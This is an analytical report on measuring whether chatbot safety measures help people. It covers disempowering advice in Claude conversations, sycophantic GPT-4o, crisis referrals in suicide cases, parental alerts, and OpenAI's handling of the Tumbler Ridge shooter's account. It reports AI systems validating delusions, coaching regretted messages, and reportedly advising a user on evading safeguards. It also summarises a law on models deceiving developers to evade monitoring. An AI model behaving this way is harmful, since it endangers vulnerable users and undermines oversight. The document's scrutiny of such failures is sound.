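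Among rated conversations, the share of positive ratings fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values (actual action distortion). In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. The summary of this group includes phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which illustrate what users wrote but are not exact quotations. Some of the messages led to rejection, blocking or worse conflict.

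That drop is less informative than it looks, because the model identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are likely to rate the conversation badly. Sharma and colleagues report a similar drop for value judgments, but they could not find any confirmed examples to check that classifier against.

In another group of about 50 conversations, which involved reality distortion, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some suffered financial losses or legal trouble. Most still expressed belief in the theories rather than regret. Among rated conversations, those with signs of actual reality distortion received more positive ratings than average, so a company that looked for harm only among its thumbs-down ratings would miss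 many of these users.

The researchers probably missed cases too, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so. They may also have counted some actions that users never took, or would have taken without Claude. They call for interviews with users, studies that follow people across several conversations, and randomized trials.

If companies train on such ratings, they could make the problem worse, as OpenAI did in April. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict how good people will find a response and provide a reward signal for training. They wrote 360 synthetic conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more responses barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This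 is mildly reassuring, since the preference model did not favor such answers as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to reduce them either.

### A higher score than the previous model

Both cases show that comparing a new model's approval score with the old model's, the easiest standard for a company to use, can mislead. The April version of GPT-4o did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's A/B test but was more sycophantic. In Anthropic's data, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over roughly the same period.

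The two trends may have a harmless common cause. As models improve, users have fewer simple failures to complain about, so approval rises and personal conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause, and they note that the timing only partly fits the release of new Claude models. Whatever the cause, a team that aimed to beat the previous year's approval score would have done so easily, and would have had no reason, from the score alone, to look for the other trend.

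The same comparison can count against a safer model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Khaleej Times, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and announced a "Code Orange". One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

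In the vaccination trial, doctors who came closer to the achievable benchmarks, which were based on the best performers, were vaccinating more people, and earlier research had already shown that vaccines protect people. No comparable research shows that people who approve of a chatbot's answers benefit from following them.

A company could learn more by asking users again a few weeks later, when some of those who had sent a message they regretted would say so. This is one way to put OpenAI's idea of long-term satisfaction into practice. But it would probably miss the harm to people who still believed what the chatbot had confirmed. To find them, the company would need information from someone else, such as a relative or a doctor.

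## Crisis-line referrals and alerts to relatives

Researchers know little about how often crisis-line referrals and alerts to relatives lead to help, and even less about whether they prevent deaths. A referral is meant to get the user to call, and an alert is meant to get a relative to check on the user. Both should be easier to evaluate than most safety behaviors, because someone could ask the user or the relative whether these steps happened.

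### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16, after months of conversations with the chatbot about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, giving 181 of them a probability score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

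In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* summarizes a later count by The Washington Post, which used account data from the parents' lawyers.

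| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's parents | Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| OpenAI | Times ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people | More than 100 |
| The Washington Post | Warnings against suicide from ChatGPT | 74 |

The last two figures don't necessarily conflict, because advice to talk to a parent might count as a referral but not as a warning. Few outsiders can check this, because OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the family had chosen to keep only selected parts sealed, leaving the court to decide what becomes public.

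OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had validated everything Adam said, and called it disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability. If the family is right, the referrals were a small part of conversations that otherwise made things worse, and developers can learn very little by counting them.

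OpenAI also said that, in the days and weeks before he died, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. If so, he had done what a referral is meant to get people to do, and the failure came afterwards. The company's count of more than 100 referrals would be the same if he had ignored every one. A California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report a count of referrals each year.

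According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A safeguard that judged each message separately would have missed the risk, although the weekly number of flagged messages had been rising for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some of its safeguards might not activate during longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

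The Raines' lawsuit may establish more of the facts. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, including this one, and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order did not address who was responsible for the deaths.

Even a full public record of this case would show only that referrals can fail, not how often they do. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. Someone who called a crisis line and felt better has no reason to sue, and may never tell ChatGPT about it.

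In other cases, nobody knows what the user did with the referral. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided in ChatGPT for months before dying by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know how serious her condition was, and her family found the conversations only months later. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

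### Whether people use the referral

Most research on chatbots and suicide examines only the chatbot's reply. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, searched six databases for studies from January 2020 to December 2025 and found 29 papers. Twenty only audited what chatbots write when someone discloses a risk of suicide. The other nine developed chatbots or evaluation methods, tried to get around safeguards, or combined several approaches. The reviewers call for research that follows up with people and measures how the responses affect clinical outcomes.

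They also found that chatbots often needed several exchanges before they gave a referral, and did worst when the risk was moderate or ambiguous. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, by contrast, 99.7% of first replies recommended outside help, possibly because the simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts at once and the models were newer than most of those in the review. A high referral rate for explicit disclosures may therefore be weak evidence of how chatbots respond to users who only hint at their distress.

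Users may also have good reasons not to call. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), reports that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. A crisis line may also call the police if someone seems to be in immediate danger, which can frighten people from groups at higher risk of police violence. Others don't know that helplines exist. A chatbot that repeatedly gives the number helps only with this last problem.

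*Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a way to address reluctance to use crisis services among users of Koko, a mental health app. When classifiers identified posts that suggested the writer was in crisis, the app offered crisis services. Only 21.8% of these users said they were very likely to use them. The most common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

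The researchers randomly assigned users to either the ordinary referral or a version with a short automated exercise designed to overcome such barriers. Several hours later, they asked users whether they had contacted a crisis service. Among those who answered, reported use was 23% higher in the group that received the exercise. This is a relative increase, so if 30% reported using a service without the exercise, about 37% would report it with the exercise.

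Both groups in the trial received a referral, which avoided the ethical problem of withholding a crisis number but meant the trial couldn't show whether a referral is better than none. Its main weakness is that only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up question. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group had 1,000 people, of whom 413 answered, and that 130 of those in the ordinary group and 160 in the exercise group said they had used a service. That would be an increase of 23%, but a difference of only 30 people. If the share who used a service among the 587 people in each group who didn't answer was just five percentage points higher in the ordinary group, the overall difference would almost disappear.

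The result is still more useful to a developer than any referral rate, because it concerns what people did after a referral and compares two designs a company could use. But contacting a service is only a proxy for safety, and people on Koko in the 2010s may react differently from people who have confided in a chatbot for months.

Search engines have shown helpline notices for years, so their data might reveal effects on a larger scale. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analyzed ten months of anonymous suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It found no association between seeing a notice and later searches about suicide.

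This finding is a reason not to assume that notices work, but it is weak evidence that they don't. The researchers did not assign the notices at random. If search engines show notices mainly for the most alarming searches, people who see them will already be at higher risk, which could hide a benefit. Searches are also a poor proxy for safety. A person who calls a helpline might keep searching about suicide that evening, while someone who stops searching may have recovered, switched to another device or died.

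### Whether crisis lines prevent deaths

Even if a referral leads to a call, its value depends on how well the crisis line can help the caller. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed the research and concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking. Researchers can ask callers how they feel at the beginning and end of a call, but they can't ethically turn away a random half of callers to compare outcomes.

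In 2017 the American rapper Logic gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study deaths when he released a song about a suicidal man who calls a helpline and recovers. The song's title was the national crisis line's phone number. *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides in the United States* (Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2021) compared calls and suicides with the numbers expected from earlier trends. During the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the line received about 9,915 more calls than expected, and there were about 245 fewer suicides than expected, with an uncertainty interval of 36 to 453.

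If the calls caused the whole reduction, they would have prevented one suicide for every 40 extra calls, which is hard to believe. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as estimating that three or four of every 100 people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. At that rate, fewer than 20 of 9,915 people at high risk would die in 34 days. Callers may be in more immediate danger than Litman's average, but probably not by enough to explain 245 fewer deaths. The song's story of someone who recovers may have helped many listeners who never called, and something unrelated to the song may also have contributed.

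This study gives chatbot developers some reason to think crisis lines help, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of what a referral achieves. It also suggests that the words accompanying a crisis line's phone number may matter as much as the number itself.

### When a chatbot withdraws

A chatbot can give the right crisis-line number and still leave the user feeling dismissed. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens as a conversation becomes more worrying. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each message introduced one of seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt, and their order varied randomly between clients.

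The therapists judged 829 responses on five points:

- Did the model name the danger that the client had described?
- Did it express empathy or concern?
- Did it encourage the client to seek support from others?
- Did it give a specific resource, such as a crisis line?
- Did it invite the client to keep talking about the problem?

As the client showed more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, and it often failed to acknowledge the risk factors explicitly. This is contrary to clinical practice. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking patients about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and that treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it.

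Each message added one risk factor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rising risk from that of a longer conversation. The model might have stopped inviting users to continue even if the seven messages had contained no risk factors. To tell the two effects apart, the researchers would need conversations of the same length with fewer risk factors. They also tested only one model, which is less widely used than ChatGPT or Claude. They acknowledge that their results don't directly address the effect on users.

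People disagree about whether a chatbot should end a conversation with a person in crisis. The Raines fault OpenAI because its systems never stopped their son's conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation may effectively abandon the person, which may itself be harmful. Both could be right if the best response is to refuse dangerous information and keep talking until a human takes over. But no outcome study shows that this works better than ending the conversation, and an audit that only counts how often chatbots give crisis-line numbers would score both approaches the same.

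### How OpenAI alerts relatives

An alert can reach a relative even if the distressed user never calls a crisis line. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an email, text message or push notification if the company's systems detect a high-risk situation. The alerts first covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI extended them to eating disorders in August 2026. Parents who have not linked their account do not receive them.

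In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a similar option, called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out directly and suggests ways to start the conversation.
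3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, but it doesn't include any of the conversation.

The human review should prevent many of the false alarms that a classifier alone would produce for such a rare event. The warning that a friend may get a message might also lead some users to call that friend first. Others might remove their contact, which they can do at any time, or continue the conversation in a different chatbot. People who most want to hide their distress, as Sophie Rottenberg seems to have done, may never nominate anyone.

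OpenAI's announcement contains no results. It does not report how many people enrolled in any earlier test, what share of alerts the reviewers expect to be correct, or what contacts do after receiving an alert. To learn whether the alerts help, the company would have to ask users and their contacts what happened.

Their stories would be valuable but easy to misread. If Litman's estimate applied to the people behind 1,000 correct alerts, then without the alerts about 30 to 40 of them would die by suicide over the next couple of years, and at least 960 would survive. Many relatives would believe that the message had saved a life, and some would be right, but the company couldn't tell which.

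### A test in which the alerts did not arrive

The advocacy group Common Sense Media has tested whether parental alerts reach parents. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results on October 7, 2026, in *ChatGPT for Teens*, a review of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before starting a conversation.

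On these accounts, the testers played four teenagers aged 13 to 17 who were dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. Each conversation contained explicit disclosures and lasted a set time, from less than five minutes to an hour. They also received a few alerts while running their standard set of mental health prompts on older accounts.

| Accounts | What the testers did | Alerts received |
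|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new, free accounts | Explicit crisis conversations lasting up to an hour | None |
| One paid account before the August launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One paid account after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

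The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a teenager's messages are. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then discloses a crisis for the first time would have little protection.

OpenAI objects that the testers didn't wait long enough. The company told the institute that newly linked accounts need about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and has since added this to a help page. According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, responded that several of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

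The number of these accounts matters, but the institute says only that some were linked for less than three hours and others for more. Suppose the system alerts parents in half of such conversations. If two accounts had passed the waiting period, there would be a one in four chance that neither triggered an alert. With five accounts, the chance of no alerts would be only one in 32, so a test with five or more would be strong evidence that the alerts are unreliable even after the waiting period.

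The explanation based on account history is less certain. The accounts that produced alerts had a longer history, but they were also paid, had been linked for weeks and had received hundreds of prompts. Any of these differences could have mattered. To find out, the testers could link new accounts, wait a day, use half only for homework and the other half for worrying conversations, and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

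The institute and OpenAI also disagree about crisis referrals. Psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from within the institute, reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses to these prompts before the August launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period.

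Both could be right, because the institute measured a rate and OpenAI may have been describing a count. Suppose teenagers had 1,000 conversations a week that warranted a hotline before the launch and 2,000 afterwards, perhaps because school started again or because OpenAI identified more users as minors. At the institute's rates, the number of hotline displays would rise from 330 to 460, even though a teenager in crisis became less likely to see one. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of conversations that warranted a hotline and defining "warranted".

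The institute's before-and-after comparison has weaknesses too. It used the same prompts in both periods, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused the decline. The institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed with one another. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it receives some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

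Testing with fictional teenagers can show whether an alert arrives, but not whether it helps. The institute criticizes the alerts it did receive for omitting the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for parents to act. It also reports that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. A fast phone call is probably better than an email that a parent reads the next morning, but neither test measured how a parent would respond. One fictional teenager was a 14-year-old girl living with an abusive father. The institute counted the lack of an alert in her case as a failure, but an alert could put a real girl in her position in more danger if her father were the linked parent.

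## The banned ChatGPT account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

When a user seems likely to hurt someone else, an AI company can close the account or tell the police. Closing the account only takes away the chatbot, while telling the police, like alerting a parent, involves someone who can act offline. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia and decided not to tell the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

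### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

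According to Mother Jones (2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence at length, and a group of alarmed employees debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided that the case did not warrant it.

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students and a staff member and then herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

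### What the ban achieved

The safeguard worked by the process measure. OpenAI's classifier flagged a dangerous account among those of hundreds of millions of users, people reviewed it, and the company closed it. A dashboard in July 2025 would have shown a correct detection and a completed ban. OpenAI learned of the shooting from the news. The police didn't know about the account, so they couldn't have told the company anything about its owner.

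A count of banned accounts, though, includes those of people who return to ChatGPT, as this person soon did. OpenAI can't tell from its own records how often that happens, because the returning users it misses look like new customers. It could estimate the rate by having testers break the rules, get banned and sign up again, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute used fictional teenagers to test parental alerts.

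The ban may also have left the company with less information. The closed account could produce no further warnings, and if the user had moved to another company's chatbot, OpenAI would not have seen those conversations. Most bans for violence happen "directly between OpenAI and the user", according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), so no one else learns there was a reason for concern.

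What ChatGPT wrote to the shooter is still in dispute. In September 2026 Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had advised her on how to get around its safeguards. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, which said that ChatGPT joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If these reports are accurate, the chatbot's refusals failed in a case where the detection system succeeded, and a count of bans would not reveal that failure.

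### What OpenAI changed

The table lists four of the changes and commitments in O'Leary's letter, the weakness each addresses, and evidence that could show whether each helps.

| Change | Weakness in this case | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Referral criteria that don't require the user to discuss a target, means and timing | The account fell short of the threshold | How often police find a real threat in the additional cases |
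| A direct contact with Canadian police | None, because OpenAI made no referral | Time from referral to police action |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI missed the second account | Share of testers' new accounts that OpenAI catches |
| Periodic review of the automated thresholds | Possibly the failure to notice the second account | Dangerous conversations in a sample from below the threshold |

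The looser criteria matter most, and OpenAI seems to have begun work on them before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted mental health, behavioral and police experts about its criteria "several months ago", and that it would refer the account banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. The letter doesn't say exactly when the criteria changed. If the new ones took effect before February 10, a user OpenAI had already investigated met its criteria for referral for some time before the shooting, and the company didn't go back to her case.

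A company could avoid that mistake without outcome data by rechecking its old borderline cases whenever it lowers a threshold. OpenAI's published commitments don't include this.

The case also shows that the old criterion, which required an imminent threat, would miss people who were dangerous but not about to act, even if reviewers applied it perfectly. The company was probably right in June 2025 that an attack was not imminent, since the user did not attack until eight months later.

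### Lawsuits and a disputed diagnosis

In April 2026 Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The families of seven victims sued the company and Altman that month. In July, British Columbia announced that it was also preparing a lawsuit (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*). Another 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September.

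In the September complaints, the plaintiffs give a different explanation of what went wrong. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this, calling it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision and saying that public relations played no part.

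What OpenAI should learn depends on which account is right. If the investigators applied a threshold that was too strict, looser criteria are a sensible remedy. If they had already judged the threat credible and someone with other priorities overruled them, looser criteria might not fix the problem, and OpenAI would need to change who makes the decision. The court cases may eventually settle the question, but facts have come out slowly. The RCMP's investigation was still "active and ongoing" in July (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*). In August, media outlets that had gone to court for police documents obtained hundreds of heavily redacted pages (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026, *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*).

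### Canada's bill

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a commission to regulate social media and chatbots. Under the first-reading text, the commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording doesn't mention imminence, so it could cover many more users than OpenAI's 2025 threshold did. Companies would not have to search conversations for such content, but a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to commit serious violence, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

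Companies would also have to publish safety plans. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, chatbot companies would have to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so. The bill's detailed list for social media companies covers process measures (the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances), but not what the police found or did.

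British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues, by contrast, that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will make companies too cautious. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the legal review that the justice minister tabled in October, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

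### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published its first figure for referrals to law enforcement, reporting over 200 between July and September. It wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, a figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations the referrals came from.

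As support, OpenAI linked to news stories about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in detention and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If those dates are right, his detention began around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200, which date from July or later.

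It is also unclear whether the referral prevented a killing. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a boy's life, but it may instead have led to an innocent man losing almost two months of freedom.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on violence prevention and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but it has not committed to particular measures. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

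### What one attack can't show

Like the overdose letters in San Diego, the news from Tumbler Ridge linked a decision that had seemed routine to a named person and a death. OpenAI responded with an apology and a list of commitments. But the case became known because an attack followed. If OpenAI's staff had been equally alarmed by 300 other users that year, and none of them had hurt anyone, nobody outside the company would have heard of them. A rule that would have led OpenAI to report this user to the police might also have led it to report the other 300.

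The number of referrals it takes to prevent one attack depends on two unknown quantities:

referrals per attack prevented = 1 ÷ (share of referred users who would otherwise attack × share of those attacks that police would prevent)

At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. Suppose that one in 200 of the referred users would otherwise attack someone and that police would stop half of those attacks. OpenAI would then prevent one attack per 400 referrals, or two a year. If instead one in 10,000 would attack and police would stop a quarter of the attacks, OpenAI would prevent one per 40,000 referrals, or one every 50 years. The published number of referrals is compatible with both estimates.

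The harm from a wrongful referral is just as uncertain. It could range from an awkward conversation with an officer to a frightening armed visit or weeks in a cell. People with violent thoughts they would never act on may also stop mentioning them to a chatbot, which could have encouraged them to get help. Because violent plans are rare among users, a lower threshold adds mostly false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that already can't keep up.

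It is also uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Eby said after the attack that OpenAI had had an opportunity to prevent it. To prevent the attack, a referral would have had to reach the right officers, they would have needed legal grounds to act, such as by removing weapons or arranging treatment, and the effect would have had to last until February. Police documents describe the shooter as "obsessed" with guns (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was 'obsessed' with guns*). This makes it more plausible that officers would have found cause for concern, but not that they could have kept her away from weapons for eight months.

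### The records that would answer these questions

To base its threshold on evidence, OpenAI would need to know what happened to the users it referred and to those it didn't. It would also need to work backward from attacks, because studying only flagged accounts would miss the attackers it never flagged.

| Group | What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Users OpenAI referred | What police found and did, any harm to the user, and any violence over the next two years | How often referrals are justified, and what the mistakes cost |
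| Users OpenAI reviewed but did not refer | Violence over the same two years, and any new accounts | How many dangerous users fall below the threshold |
| People who carried out serious attacks | Whether they had an account, and whether OpenAI flagged it | How many attackers the system misses |

Comparing the first two groups directly would be misleading because OpenAI refers the users it is most worried about, who may commit more violence than the others even if every referral helps. A fairer comparison would use cases near the referral threshold. Because its criteria have changed, OpenAI could identify the users it reviewed under the old rules and would refer today, and compare them with similar users it has referred since the change. The Tumbler Ridge shooter belongs to the earlier group.

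Mass shootings are too rare for such a comparison, so researchers would need a broader outcome, such as any charge for a violent offense. Suppose that 5% of users near the threshold would be charged within two years and that a referral prevents a quarter of these offenses. With 800 users in each group, researchers would expect 40 charges without referrals and 30 with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 3,200 in each group, they would expect 160 and 120, which would probably be enough to detect the effect. At the current rate, OpenAI would take about four years to refer 3,200 users, and longer if some of those users weren't borderline cases. Several companies could get there sooner by pooling their data. Charges are also an imperfect measure, because police may be more likely to discover an offense by someone they already know about.

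OpenAI can't collect these records alone. Tracking people it decided not to report would invade their privacy, so an independent body would probably have to match the names with police records and return only totals. For the users OpenAI does refer, Canadian police could use their direct contact with the company to report back what they found. O'Leary's letter gives the purpose of that contact as getting information from OpenAI to the police quickly, and includes no request for the police to share their findings.

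## Laws and databases for reporting AI incidents

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents, and public databases collect other incidents from the news. The new laws in California and New York cover much larger disasters, so they would almost certainly not require a company to report a user's suicide after a conversation with a chatbot. European law defines serious incidents more broadly, but a company would have to report the death only if it found out about it and suspected that its model had contributed.

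### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since January 2026, these "frontier developers" have had to report every critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

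- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

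A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight.

A suicide after a chat fits none of these. The law doesn't define losing control of a model, so a bereaved family could argue that the company had done so, but a chatbot that gives a bad answer in ordinary use hardly seems to qualify. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had too few victims to count as a catastrophe, and because the threshold applies to each incident separately, 1,000 suicides after 1,000 separate conversations wouldn't count either.

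An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. The amendments therefore excluded some near misses that a regulator could have learned from before anyone was hurt.

New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. They report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which opened a registration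 portal for developers in November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that a similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027.

Both states require a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could provide all four without explaining which safeguards had failed. Members of the public can also file reports, but the offices are only required to review those from developers, so parents who report their child's death might never get a reply.

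### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a violation of fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers to report a death within 10 days, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and other serious incidents within 15 days.

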